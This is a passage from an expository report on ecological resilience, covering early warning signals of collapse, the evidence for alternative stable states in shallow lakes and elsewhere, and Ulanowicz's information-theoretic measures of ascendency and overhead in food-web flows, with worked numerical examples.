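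All these return rates describe small deviations. *Return times and resilience*, an appendix to the 1997 article by Ludwig and colleagues, points out that a system can also return slowly because a large disturbance has pushed it close to the threshold, where the forces in either direction are weak. In the forest with r = 0.5, a population that starts at x = 1 takes 2 years to come within 0.1 of the low equilibrium, one that starts at 1.9 takes 8.6 years, and one that starts at 1.99 takes 13.8 years. The return rate alone would predict 3.8 and 3.9 years for the last two. Slow recovery can therefore reveal a threshold even when the return rate is high, but only after a disturbance that nearly crossed it.

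### Slowing down as a warning

The slowing of recovery near a fold is called critical slowing down, and ecologists hope to use it as a warning of collapse. They can detect it without disturbing the system themselves. When recovery is slow, the effects of one year's weather persist into the next, so successive measurements become more alike (their autocorrelation rises). The effects also accumulate, so the variance rises.

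The standard formulas for a population near equilibrium under random disturbance show how large these changes would be in the budworm forest. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.55, the correlation between one year and the next would rise from 0.52 to 0.78, and the variance would grow 2.6-fold if the random disturbances stayed the same size. At r = 0.559 the correlation would be 0.94, but this strongest signal would come too late for yearly surveys to measure, because a deviation would take 17.5 years to shrink to 37% of its original size and the forest would keep growing in the meantime.

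Laboratory experiments have confirmed that slowing down happens in living populations. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Critical slowing down provides advance warning of population collapse*, studied budding yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls and share the resulting sugars, so a sparse population grows poorly and can die out where a dense one would thrive. The researchers diluted the cultures into fresh medium every day, with heavier dilution acting as a higher death rate, and used many replicate cultures to map the stable density and the threshold directly. Their full report, *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, found that populations nearer the fold were more vulnerable to disturbance and had larger, longer-lasting fluctuations.

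Annelies Veraart and colleagues tested the return rate more directly in 2012 with cyanobacteria, which photosynthesize but are harmed by strong light. A dense culture shades itself and survives light that would kill a sparse one. The team raised the light in steps and repeatedly removed a small part of the population to see how fast it grew back. Recovery slowed and autocorrelation rose before the collapse, with the slowing visible over a wide range of light levels. Because of random variation, the team still could not predict when the collapse would come, so they suggested using the signals to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

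Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported the closest thing to a field test in 2011. Over three years, they gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to Peter Lake in Michigan, where small fish had dominated, and monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. The food web in Peter Lake reorganized, and warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. This is stronger evidence than a historical record because the researchers chose the lake in advance and had another for comparison. But they manipulated only one lake, and a food web can reorganize as predators increase without passing through a fold.

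### False alarms and missed transitions

Slowing down can also occur when there is no second regime. Suppose a fish stock grows as n(1 − n) while people catch a fraction h of it per unit of time. Its equilibrium and its return rate are both 1 − h. As fishing increases from h = 0.1 to h = 0.9, the stock shrinks smoothly and its return rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although there is no threshold below which the stock would collapse. If fishing stops, the remaining fish recover along the same path. Kefi and colleagues (2013) found that variance and autocorrelation could rise before both abrupt and gradual changes in several ecosystem models. These signals are therefore evidence that a system is losing engineering resilience, but an ecologist needs other evidence to conclude that a sudden collapse is near.

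A system can also collapse without its recovery slowing down first. In a simple model by Menck and colleagues, rainforest needs a minimum tree cover to sustain its own rainfall. Above that minimum, forest grows and dies at fixed rates, and below it the trees only die. With a growth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.2, the equilibrium cover is 80% and the return rate is 0.8. If the climate becomes drier and the minimum rises from 20% to 70%, the distance to the threshold falls from 60 percentage points to 10, but the forest still recovers from small losses at a rate of 0.8. The model switches abruptly at the minimum, whereas in a real forest the effect of tree cover on rainfall would probably be more gradual. Still, the model shows that a threshold can approach without affecting conditions near the equilibrium, in which case no measurement of small fluctuations can detect the approach.

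Yeast falls between these extremes. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore compared cultures under different kinds of stress. Variability and autocorrelation rose before collapse whether the death rate slowly increased or food slowly ran short. But when several conditions changed at once, the link between recovery speed and basin size could break down. Most ecosystems face several changes at once, so this limit is more serious in the field than in the laboratory.

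Short records make both kinds of error more likely. Autocorrelation calculated from 40 yearly surveys is imprecise, and a run of unusual years can look like a trend. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) treated detection as a problem of estimating error rates and developed methods that make the assumptions behind a warning explicit. Historical collapses are a poor test of those rates because researchers pick them already knowing the outcome, and some systems will have drifted towards collapse by chance.

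*Resilience indicators* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2015) describes a less demanding use for the signals: ranking similar ecosystems, such as a set of reefs or lakes, by how close each may be to a tipping point. Ranking doesn't require predicting a date, but it still assumes that, among the ecosystems compared, those that recover faster also have larger basins. The two budworm states at r = 0.5 show how this assumption can fail.

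### Diversity in a plankton food web

A change that speeds recovery may not enlarge the basin, and vice versa. Wojcik, Ceulemans and Gaedke (2021), in *Functional diversity buffers the effects of a pulse perturbation*, tested this in a model of plankton with three feeding levels. The simplest version was a chain of three species, one per level. The most diverse was a web of eight, in which prey could grow fast or defend themselves and predators could be choosy or eat everything. They added a single pulse of nutrients, as a storm might wash into a lake, and measured resistance (how little the populations were disturbed at first), resilience (whether the system returned to its original regime) and elasticity (how quickly it returned). Their "elasticity" is engineering resilience, and their "resilience" is close to ecological resilience.

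Diversity generally improved resistance. In the chain, the extra nutrients fed a burst of algae and then of grazers, which ate the algae down to very low numbers. In the web, the grazers mostly depleted the fast-growing algae, and the defended algae survived. Diversity also protected whole feeding levels from extinction. Under one set of conditions, the chain's bottom level was likely to die out after pulses of about 3,000 micrograms of nitrogen per litre, about three times the normal concentration in the inflow. The web's bottom level lasted until pulses reached about 7,000. Single species in the web could also die out at about 3,000, but the remaining algae kept part of the food web alive.

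The model can also have two regimes, a productive one with many top predators and small fluctuations, and an unproductive one with large fluctuations. In the chain, a pulse of about 200 was often enough to tip the productive regime into the unproductive one. In the web, the productive regime survived pulses of about 5,000 at some points in its cycle. The comparison used slightly different feeding conditions for the chain and the web, because they did not have two regimes under the same ones. The unproductive regime was harder to leave in both and also tended to recover faster, so the worse regime was more resilient by either measure.

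Diversity had no consistent effect on the speed of recovery. Under some conditions the food web recovered about ten times as fast as the food chain, but under others more diverse systems were slower. In one setting, more diverse systems recovered faster from small nutrient pulses and more slowly from larger ones. Identical pulses at slightly different points in a population cycle could also have very different effects, depending on whether there were enough grazers to stop the algae from using the extra nutrients.

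Experiments on real communities also show that the measures can conflict. *Meta‐analysis on pulse disturbances reveals differences in functional and compositional recovery* found that systems that changed less when disturbed tended to recover more completely but more slowly. The slower speed may be partly arithmetic, since a system that has changed little has little to recover.

### Resilience of what, to what

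Ludwig and colleagues argued that the resilience of a system depends on what people want from it, the period they care about, and the kind and size of disturbance they expect. Carpenter and three co-authors made the same point in the title of a 2001 article, *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* The period alone can change whether a system counts as resilient. As *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) notes, many researchers consider a coral reef resilient if it recovers from a hurricane over decades, but people who depend on the reef may need it to recover sooner.

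The kind of disturbance can even reverse the ranking of two states. In the budworm forest with r = 0.5, the threshold is at x = 2. If disturbances are equally likely to leave the population at any density between 0 and 10, the low state has a basin stability of 20% and the outbreak state 80%. If disturbances instead multiply or divide the population, so that densities from 0.1 to 1 are as likely as densities from 1 to 10, the low state has 65% and the outbreak state 35%, although nothing in the forest has changed. Moths arriving from elsewhere add a certain number of larvae whatever the local density, while a warm, dry spring multiplies the larvae already there. A forester would need to know which is the greater threat before calling the low state fragile.

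## Do ecosystems really have alternative regimes?

Ecological resilience applies only where an ecosystem can cross a threshold into another regime. The budworm forest is now a doubtful example of this, so better evidence has to come from other ecosystems.

### What would show two regimes

Two regimes are alternatives only if both can exist under the same external conditions. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, call a condition external if it affects the system but the system does not affect it. Rainfall is usually external to a pond, but murkiness is not, because the pond's own algae cloud the water.

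One test is to start identical ponds with different mixtures of species and see whether they stay different. Another is to disturb a system, for instance by removing a predator, and see whether the old community returns after the predator is put back. The new state has to persist, and Schröder and colleagues ask for at least one full turnover, long enough for every original individual to die and leave a successor. That takes days for microbes but could take more than a century for a forest.

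The most thorough test looks for hysteresis. The experimenter slowly changes an outside condition in one direction and then back, to see whether the system switches at a different value in each direction, as the model budworm forest does. The experimenter has to let the system settle at each step before measuring it. A lake with only one regime may take ten years to respond to a cut in nutrients, so measuring too early would wrongly suggest that it returns by a different path. If the nutrient supply then stays constant, the slow lake eventually returns to the state it previously had at that supply, but a lake in a second regime does not.

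Ecologists disagree about the evidence partly because they use the term "alternative stable states" differently. Beisner and colleagues (2003) point out that some use it for shifts caused by a disturbance to populations, and others for shifts caused by a change in environmental conditions.

### Sudden changes and two-peaked data

Field ecologists can rarely run these tests. They often rely instead on records of abrupt change, or on surveys in which sites fall into two groups, but both patterns can arise in systems with only one regime. A standard model of phosphorus in a lake shows how. In scaled units, the amount of phosphorus in the water, x, changes at the rate

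dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here a is the inflow from the land, and bx is the loss through the outlet and into the sediment. The last term is the phosphorus the sediment releases back into the water. It increases steeply at first and then levels off.

With b = 0.6, the lake has two regimes over a range of inflows. As the inflow slowly rises, phosphorus stays at or below 0.41 until the inflow reaches 0.102, then jumps to 1.02. When the inflow falls again, phosphorus stays high until the inflow reaches 0.090, then drops from 0.79 to 0.24.

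With b = 0.7, the lake has a single regime at every inflow, but its response is still steep. Raising the inflow by a fifth, from 0.142 to 0.170, doubles the phosphorus from 0.4 to 0.8. If the inflow rose quickly, a monitoring record would show an abrupt change, yet lowering the inflow would bring phosphorus back along the same path. A survey of many such lakes could also be misleading. If their inflows were spread evenly between 0.06 and 0.25, about 43% would have phosphorus between 0.1 and 0.4, 42% between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 15% in between, so the distribution would have two peaks even though no lake has two regimes.

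Slow cycles can also look like regime shifts. Schröder and colleagues cite the northern Pacific, where longer records suggested that some often-cited shifts were part of a regular oscillation. Two peaks in the data are more convincing evidence of alternative states when they come from controlled experiments. *Biogeomorphic feedback between plant growth and flooding causes alternative stable states* reports two peaks in plant biomass from experiments with alfalfa in a flume, an artificial channel. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can hint at alternative states, but that ecologists also need experiments and models.

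### Clear and turbid lakes

Shallow lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two regimes. Many are either clear and full of underwater plants or turbid and full of algae. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes feedbacks that maintain each condition. In a clear lake, enough light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. The plants hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and give zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae, shelter from fish. In a turbid lake, the bottom is too dark for plants. Waves and feeding fish stir up the bare sediment, and the fish eat so many of the unsheltered zooplankton that the algae grow unchecked.

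These feedbacks make two regimes plausible, but other processes could still outweigh them. The most dramatic evidence came from biomanipulation, in which managers remove the fish that eat zooplankton or add larger fish that prey on them. Some turbid lakes then cleared and filled with plants. Supporters of the theory cited these results but warned that the water would have to stay clear for years to confirm it.

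*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) cites monitoring and sediment records showing that lakes typically became turbid again within 5 to 10 years if nutrient levels stayed high. *Drying out fish ponds, for an entire growth season* (2024) describes a similar return, with plants covering 56% of the ponds in the first year after drying but algae dominating by the fourth.

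These reversals are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. The theory predicts two regimes only at intermediate nutrient levels, for example between 50 and 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. Above that range only the turbid regime exists, so a lake that managers have cleared should turn turbid again. A reversal is evidence against the theory only if the lake's phosphorus level was within the range.

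### A test on 902 lakes

Davidson and colleagues looked for two regimes in 2,986 summer averages from 780 lakes in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States. They compared nutrients with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae. Averaging several years of data removes much of the year-to-year variation, so it should reveal two clearer groups if lakes have two regimes, or bring the lakes closer to a single line if they have one.

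The researchers checked how well a line fitted the relationship between phosphorus and chlorophyll, and whether the lakes' distances from that line or their chlorophyll values formed two groups. The three checks worked on simulated lakes, and the real lakes resembled the simulation with one regime. In the 99 lakes with enough data to average over five years, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83% in the five-year averages. Neither the distances from the line nor the chlorophyll values formed two groups.

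Daniel Graeber, one of the researchers, concluded in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that two stable states do not appear to occur in reality, at least in temperate lakes. Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues (2024) again found a gradual long-term relationship across 159 lakes in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes*. Five of the eight authors had also worked on the 2023 study, so this is not fully independent support.

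The two regimes in the main simulation were far apart, which made them easy to detect. Regimes closer together would be harder to find. At 1.6 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, the average for the real lakes, the simulation's equations give 64 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in one state and 242 in the other. The real lakes averaged 57. The researchers also repeated the analysis over a limited range of nutrients, in case two regimes exist only there, and saw broadly the same pattern, but only 27 lakes in that range had five-year averages.

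A more basic problem is that the phosphorus concentration in a lake is not an external condition, because it includes the phosphorus inside the algae and depends on how much the plants take up and how much fish and waves stir up from the bottom. Two lakes with the same inflow could be in different regimes, one clear with 60 micrograms of phosphorus per litre and 24 of chlorophyll, and the other turbid with 150 and 60. Chlorophyll is 40% of phosphorus in both, so they would lie on the same line in a graph of algae against phosphorus. The 2023 data are therefore good evidence that algae track the phosphorus in the water, but weaker evidence that a given inflow can produce only one regime. Lakes where people have reduced nutrients provide better evidence on that point, and Davidson and colleagues report that most long-term studies of them found gradual change.

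A lake with a sloping bottom may lose its underwater plants gradually even if each patch loses them suddenly, because plants disappear first from the deeper water, where there is less light. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery*, took depth into account and found different thresholds for the collapse and recovery of underwater plants in surveyed lakes. Hysteresis would produce this difference, though a survey is less direct evidence than following one lake through collapse and recovery.

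Other recent work has not settled the matter. In *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes*, Soranno, Hanly and colleagues (2025) linked such changes to climate and found them more likely where people had disturbed the surrounding land less. But a lake with only one regime could also change abruptly when the climate does. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) still treats shallow lakes as the classic case of a fold with hysteresis. It describes a lake whose sediment shows that it swung between clear and turbid conditions for years before staying turbid. The lake could have been crossing a threshold repeatedly, but ordinary variation between years might look much the same.

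### Direct experiments

Schröder and colleagues searched the literature for experiments that could show two regimes directly, and found 35. They judged 14 inconclusive, mostly because the experiments were too short. Thirteen of the other 21 showed two regimes and eight did not.

| Experiments | Two regimes | No second regime | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |
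| Freshwater | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Land | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Marine | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the positive results came from the laboratory. If the setting made no difference, a gap this large between laboratory and field would occur only about 3% of the time. But the two groups of experiments also used different organisms, mainly microbes, plankton and insects in the laboratory and longer-lived species in the field. Steady laboratory conditions may allow regimes that changing weather would disrupt, or the regimes may be harder to detect outdoors.

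Field studies that found alternative regimes include one of an arctic salt marsh that geese had grazed heavily. In another, a pond food web ended up in different states depending on the initial ratio of predators to prey, but only at intermediate productivity, so a test at low or high productivity would have missed the second regime.

Only one experiment conclusively tested for hysteresis by changing a condition in both directions, and it used baker's yeast. Just two experiments manipulated whole ecosystems, both shallow lakes. One found no second regime and the other was inconclusive, so in 2005 no whole-lake experiment had confirmed the best-known example of alternative regimes. The review shows that living systems can have two regimes, but its 13 positive results out of 21 are not an estimate of how common this is in nature, because researchers choose which systems to test.

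### Thresholds in 4,601 field results

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) used studies that were not designed to find thresholds. They combined 4,601 results from 24 meta-analyses, which they divided into 36 cases by type of pressure and response. The pressures included warming, fertilizer, fishing and species loss. Each result compared an ecosystem process or property, such as plant growth, with and without the pressure.

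Stronger pressure changed the response in 23 of the 36 cases. A threshold should also make the results more variable where some systems have crossed it and others have not. Variability changed significantly in 8 cases, but the pattern fit a new kind of response beyond a threshold in only 3: the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertilizer on microbial respiration. The researchers also tested whether the results fell into two separate groups and found no sign of this in any case.

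That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the test for two groups lost all its power with only moderate noise in the researchers' own simulations, which did contain thresholds. Yang, Hillebrand and colleagues find in *Low statistical power and overestimated anthropogenic impacts* that low power is widespread in field studies of global change.

Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) objected that pooling many ecosystems can hide thresholds that lie in different places. For example, suppose ten lakes each abruptly lose half their plants, the first at a pressure of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. The average plant cover falls by a steady 5 percentage points per unit of pressure, although no lake declines gradually. Lade and colleagues also argued that managers should take a possible threshold into account even if they do not know where it is, because crossing it could do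 irreversible damage.

Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) replied that thresholds may exist, but that data usually do not reveal them. They suspected publication bias, since a study that looks for a threshold and finds none is unlikely to be published on its own. They also worried that managers treat a limit as a target, as when fishing quotas drift towards the highest catch that scientists consider sustainable.

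Researchers also disagree about how long studies need to be. *Special feature: measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* (2021) uses sediment records of ecosystems that reorganized as their environment changed to argue that short studies can miss such reorganization. Hillebrand and colleagues had already objected that the theory becomes untestable if anyone can explain away a missing threshold by asking for a longer record. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (2022) attributes the opposing views partly to researchers studying different ecosystems, at different scales and with different methods.

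Researchers also use "threshold" for responses that don't involve alternative regimes. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* (2024) calls threshold responses common, and includes ecosystems that absorb a lot of disturbance with little loss of function until it becomes more severe. A forest might lose a third of its trees with little effect on its growth, then slow down sharply as more die. If growth recovers as new trees fill the gaps, the forest has only one regime. Hillebrand and colleagues' data could not show whether ecosystems have alternative regimes, because they recorded how ecosystems responded to pressure but not whether they returned to their earlier state when it ended.

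### Resilient but unwanted

Where two regimes exist, the one people dislike may be as resilient as the one they want. In the lake model with b = 0.6 and an inflow of 0.095, the clear state has 0.28 units of phosphorus, the threshold is at 0.61 and the turbid state is at 0.94, so it takes about the same change in phosphorus to push the lake out of either state. A turbid lake has feedbacks that counteract restoration, just as a clear lake has feedbacks that counteract the nutrients from a storm.

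Restoring such a lake means reducing the resilience of its turbid regime. Cutting nutrient inflow brings the turbid state closer to its threshold, and removing fish can then push the lake across it. *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* (2024) likewise suggests that nutrient cuts alone may not restore clear water and that changing the food web as well could speed recovery. Graeber, who thinks there is no second regime, argues that adding predatory fish cannot keep a lake clear in the long run and that only lasting nutrient cuts can. Both positions support cutting nutrients, but they differ on whether a single intervention in the food web can then have a lasting effect.

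### Strong, mixed and missing evidence

The evidence for alternative regimes is strongest for small, short-lived organisms in the laboratory, where researchers can control the conditions and follow many generations. The evidence is mixed for shallow lakes. Their feedbacks are well documented, but most clear water produced by biomanipulation has not lasted without nutrient cuts, and the largest long-term dataset shows no sign of two groups. *Do alternative stable states exist in large shallow Taihu Lake, China?* describes alternative regimes as unconfirmed in lakes larger than 500 square kilometres. The evidence is also mixed for savannas, forests and coral reefs, because the case for them in Schröder and colleagues' review rested on observations. For seabed and seashore communities, all three conclusive experiments found no second regime, but three tests are too few to generalize to every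 coast.

Even where there is only one regime, ecological resilience can loosely mean how far conditions can change before the system passes a limit people care about, such as the amount of algae that makes a lake unsafe for swimming. In the model lake with b = 0.7, the inflow could rise by a fifth from 0.142 before the phosphorus doubled. People choose this kind of limit, and lowering the inflow again would be enough to undo the damage. Recovery might still be slow, since fish and underwater plants can lag 10 to 15 years behind a change in nutrients. A manager who mistakes that delay for a second regime may spend money on removing fish when the lake only needs more time.

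## How does Ulanowicz measure efficiency and redundancy in a network of flows?

Testing a lake or a forest for a second regime can take decades, so some ecologists have looked for signs of robustness in how much energy or matter passes between the members of an ecosystem, which they can describe at a single moment. Robert Ulanowicz, an American theoretical ecologist, developed measures that divide these flows into an orderly part and a flexible part. The measures grew out of the older idea that a food web is steadier if energy can take many routes through it.

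### MacArthur's many pathways

MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, called a community stable if an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the others. When a species becomes too common, many kinds of predator can share the surplus, and if the species eats many kinds of prey, none of them suffers much. When a species becomes rare, predators that have other food can eat less of it without going hungry.

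To turn this into a number, MacArthur wanted a measure that was zero when each species had one predator and one prey, and that grew as links were added. With one further requirement, which he admitted was arbitrary, he arrived at

S = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of energy that follows each complete path from the bottom of the web to the top. This is the formula for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. With logarithms to base 2, a single path gives 0 and four equally used paths give 2. If one of the four carries 97% of the energy and the others 1% each, S is only about 0.24, so a path that exists but is hardly used adds little.

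MacArthur also saw that efficiency can conflict with stability. Animals need a restricted diet to be efficient, but restricted diets leave fewer paths through the food web. He suggested that natural selection favours the greatest efficiency compatible with a necessary level of stability. In the tropics, a community with many species could reach that level even if each species specialized. In the Arctic, animals would have to eat a wider range of foods, and their numbers might still vary greatly.

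He did not test whether webs with a higher S fluctuate less. His formula is a definition based on intuition, and he wrote that the choice between possible formulas depended only on their usefulness. His idea of stability is closer to resistance than to either kind of resilience.

Flows are laborious to measure, and ecologists soon applied the formula to the numbers or biomass of species instead, as *Information Across the Ecological Hierarchy* recounts. In 1972, Robert May showed that greater diversity made linear model systems more likely to be unstable. Many ecologists then abandoned information theory, according to Ulanowicz (2004) in *Quantitative methods for ecological network analysis*. In 1976, a few returned to MacArthur's flows and split his index into two parts, and Ulanowicz built his theory on that split.

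### Capacity, ascendency and overhead

Let T_ij be the amount of energy or matter that passes from i to j in a unit of time, such as the carbon that passes from prawns to fish in a year. Total system throughput, T, is the sum of all these flows. Let O_i be everything that leaves i, and I_j everything that enters j. Each measure below is a sum over all the flows in the network.

Capacity is

C = Σ T_ij log₂(T / T_ij)

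If we pick one unit of the total flow at random, the logarithm measures how surprising it would be to find that unit on the route from i to j. A route that carries half the total flow scores 1 bit, and one that carries an eighth scores 3 bits. Capacity is the average surprise multiplied by the total flow, so it is large when a lot of material moves and spreads evenly over many routes. The shares here are those of separate flows, whereas MacArthur's p was the share of a whole path.

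Ascendency is

A = Σ T_ij log₂(T_ij T / (O_i I_j))

If a unit's destination did not depend on its origin, the expected flow from i to j would be O_i I_j / T. The logarithm is positive if the actual flow is larger than this and negative if it is smaller, but the weighted sum is never negative. Ascendency is high when knowing a unit's origin makes its destination much easier to predict.

Overhead is

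Φ = Σ T_ij log₂(O_i I_j / T_ij²)

This logarithm is the sum of two simpler ones. The first, log₂(O_i / T_ij), measures the uncertainty about where a unit leaving i will go, and the second, log₂(I_j / T_ij), measures the uncertainty about where a unit arriving at j came from. If i has only one outlet and j only one supplier, both are zero.

Capacity is the sum of ascendency and overhead because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities inside them:

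(T_ij T / (O_i I_j)) × (O_i I_j / T_ij²) = T / T_ij

Because this holds for every flow, it also holds for the totals, so C = A + Φ, where C is capacity, A is ascendency and Φ is overhead. Relative ascendency, a = A/C, is the orderly share of capacity. More ascendency means less overhead if capacity is fixed, but both can rise or fall together if capacity changes.

Ulanowicz multiplies by total throughput because a value in bits does not show the size of the network, which could be a petri dish or the Serengeti. The computer scientist Baltasar Trancón y Widemann and the ecologist Christina Bogner objected to this step in *Comments on "the return of information theory"* (2016), a critique that the journal had rejected without review. They pointed out that the result depends on the base of the logarithm. Switching from base 2 to natural logarithms would make every ascendency about 31% smaller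 without any change in the ecosystem. An ascendency also cannot be compared with a throughput, since the units differ. Neither objection affects a, because the throughput and the base both cancel. Trancón y Widemann and Bogner were criticizing the presentation, and said they saw no reason to doubt the ecological findings.

### Two sources and two sinks

The formulas are easier to follow in a small network where two sources each send out 50 units and two sinks each receive 50. The total flow is always 100, and only the routes from sources to sinks vary.

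| Flows | Capacity | Ascendency | Overhead | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50, on separate routes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 and 10 from one source, 10 and 40 from the other | 172.2 | 27.8 | 144.4 | 0.16 |
| 25 on each of four routes | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

If destinations did not depend on origins, each of the four possible routes would carry 50 × 50 / 100 = 25 units. On separate routes, each flow is 50, twice the expected amount. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so each flow contributes 50 × 1 = 50, and the ascendency is 100. With four flows of 25, every flow equals the expected amount, so the ascendency is zero.

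In the middle case, the two flows of 40 are 1.6 times the expected size and contribute 54.2. The two flows of 10 are 0.4 times the expected size and contribute −26.4, for a total of 27.8. Relative ascendency, a, falls from 1 to 0.16, even though 80% of the material still follows the main routes.

If the main route to one sink breaks, that sink loses everything when the routes are separate, still receives 10 when its flows are 40 and 10, and still receives 25 when all four flows are equal. The remaining route might be able to carry more, which matters to anyone relying on it, but the formulas include only the flow each route carries now. A side route that is already full therefore gives the same overhead as one with the same current flow that could expand fivefold.

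### From prawns to alligators

The best-known illustration comes from the cypress wetlands of southern Florida. In *Quantifying sustainability*, Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009) treated three routes by which carbon passes from prawns to alligators, through turtles, large fish or snakes, as if they were a separate ecosystem. They worked out what would happen if the fish route, the most efficient, displaced the other two, and what might happen if a disease removed the fish while turtles and snakes were still there.

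The table gives flows in milligrams of carbon per square metre per year, and ascendency and overhead in that unit multiplied by bits. The last column is calculated from totals in the original account, which does not include it. In this small network, ascendency depends only on the total throughput and how it is split between the first step (prawns to their predators) and the second (those predators to alligators).

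| Routes | Throughput | Ascendency | Overhead | a | Carbon reaching alligators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtles, fish and snakes | 102.6 | 53.9 | 121.3 | 0.31 | 12.2 |
| Fish only | 121.8 | 100.3 | 0 | 1 | 31.4 |
| Turtles and snakes only | 99.7 | 44.5 | 68.2 | 0.39 | 9.3 |

With fish as the only route, ascendency almost doubles and the alligators receive more than twice as much carbon, but overhead vanishes. A virus that killed the fish would then cut off the whole supply. With all three routes in place, losing the fish lowers throughput only slightly, while overhead falls by almost half. Ulanowicz and colleagues describe the system as protecting its performance by using up its reserves, their term for overhead.

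The compensation by turtles and snakes is a large assumption, and nobody removed the fish from the wetland to test it. Prawns supply about 90.4 units in all three versions, so turtles and snakes must eat everything the fish had been eating and still pass on carbon as efficiently as before. In a real wetland, a shortage of nesting sites might limit the turtles, or birds might eat the surplus prawns. Ulanowicz and colleagues wrote only that the other routes might have buffered the loss, and said they had chosen extreme changes to make a teaching point.

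The effect of the compensation can be roughly estimated by assuming that turtles and snakes divide the prawns between them in the same proportions in both versions. Fish then originally took about 12 of the 90 units and delivered about 4 of the alligators' 12. Without compensation, the alligators would still receive about 8 units, compared with 9.3 in the published scenario. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from fish having originally supplied only about a third of the alligators' carbon.

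The fish-only network would still deliver more carbon on average than the diverse network, unless the fish were missing about two-thirds of the time. But a high average cannot keep alligators alive through a long period without fish.

### Why overhead is not the same as redundancy

The prawn example shows prawns supplying 90 units of carbon and alligators receiving 12, but leaves out the rest, which the animals respire or pass elsewhere. A full ecosystem network has imports, such as sunlight that plants capture or animals that migrate in, and exports, such as fish that people catch. It also has dissipation, mainly the heat that organisms lose through respiration. Ulanowicz divides overhead into four parts, one each for imports, exports, dissipation and the exchanges between members of the ecosystem. He calls only the last part redundancy, because it is closely tied to the number of parallel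 routes.

An invented food chain shows how far efficiency and redundancy can differ. Plants take in 100 units of energy, lose 50 as heat and pass 50 to grazers. The grazers lose 25 as heat and pass 25 to foxes, which lose it all as heat. In a second version, two species of grazer split the 50 units equally, so there are two routes from plants to foxes.

| | One grazer | Two grazers |
|---|---|---|
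| Overhead from imports | 0 | 0 |
| Overhead from exports | 0 | 0 |
| Overhead from dissipation | 225 | 250 |
| Redundancy | 75 | 150 |
| Total overhead | 300 | 400 |
| Ascendency | 351 | 351 |
| Relative ascendency, a | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The chain with one grazer has an overhead of 300, even though the foxes would starve if the grazer died out. Three-quarters of this overhead comes from dissipation. Every organism gives off heat, so an observer who knows only that a unit of energy ended as heat cannot tell which organism released it. This uncertainty counts as overhead, but the foxes still have no other source of food.

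Adding the second grazer doubles the redundancy but raises total overhead by only a third. Redundancy is therefore the better guide to parallel routes, though it does not measure them alone. Even the chain with a single route has a redundancy of 75, because energy leaving the plants can go either to the grazer or into heat, and the formula for redundancy includes some of that uncertainty.

Overhead also combines alternatives that matter to different species. Any of three predators may eat a prawn, and an alligator may get its carbon from any of three suppliers. Trancón y Widemann and Bogner calculated these separately for the three-route network and found that the uncertainty about where carbon goes was six times the uncertainty about where it comes from. So only about 17 of the 121 units of overhead reflect the alternative suppliers that would protect an alligator if the fish died. They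 had no ecological explanation for the imbalance, but argued against hiding it in a single total.

Later authors often drop the distinction between overhead and redundancy. *Socio-Ecological Networks* (Ulanowicz, 2021) and *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks* (Wei and Zhou, 2026) both use the whole of overhead, before multiplying by throughput, as a measure of redundant pathways. This is harmless in the networks they analyse, which have no imports, exports or dissipation. In such networks, a is 1 for a ring where each member passes everything to the next, and about 0.23 for three members that all feed each other equally. But in a food web that loses most of its energy as heat, counting all overhead as redundancy can make a fragile chain seem to have many alternative pathways.

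### Two meanings of efficiency

Writers on these networks often call relative ascendency "efficiency", and Ulanowicz uses it as a proxy for a system's ability to process material. Engineers usually use "efficiency" to mean useful energy out divided by energy in, which this report calls "energetic efficiency".

The two measures of efficiency differ in the Florida example. When fish are the only route, a is 1, its highest possible value, but the alligators receive 31.4 of the 90.4 units that prawns supply, an efficiency of 35% in the engineer's sense. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the fish disappear from the three-route network, a rises from 0.31 to 0.39 because there are fewer alternatives, while the share of carbon that reaches the alligators falls from 13% to 10%.

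Engines are easier to compare because engineers know every flow exactly. Panyam and Layton (2019), in *A quantitative engineering study of ecosystem robustness using thermodynamic power cycles*, calculated both quantities for 23 idealized gas-turbine and steam cycles, with components such as compressors and boilers in place of species. A basic gas turbine and a steam cycle with eight feedwater heaters both turned about 48% of their heat into useful work, but their relative ascendencies were 0.58 and 0.80, respectively.

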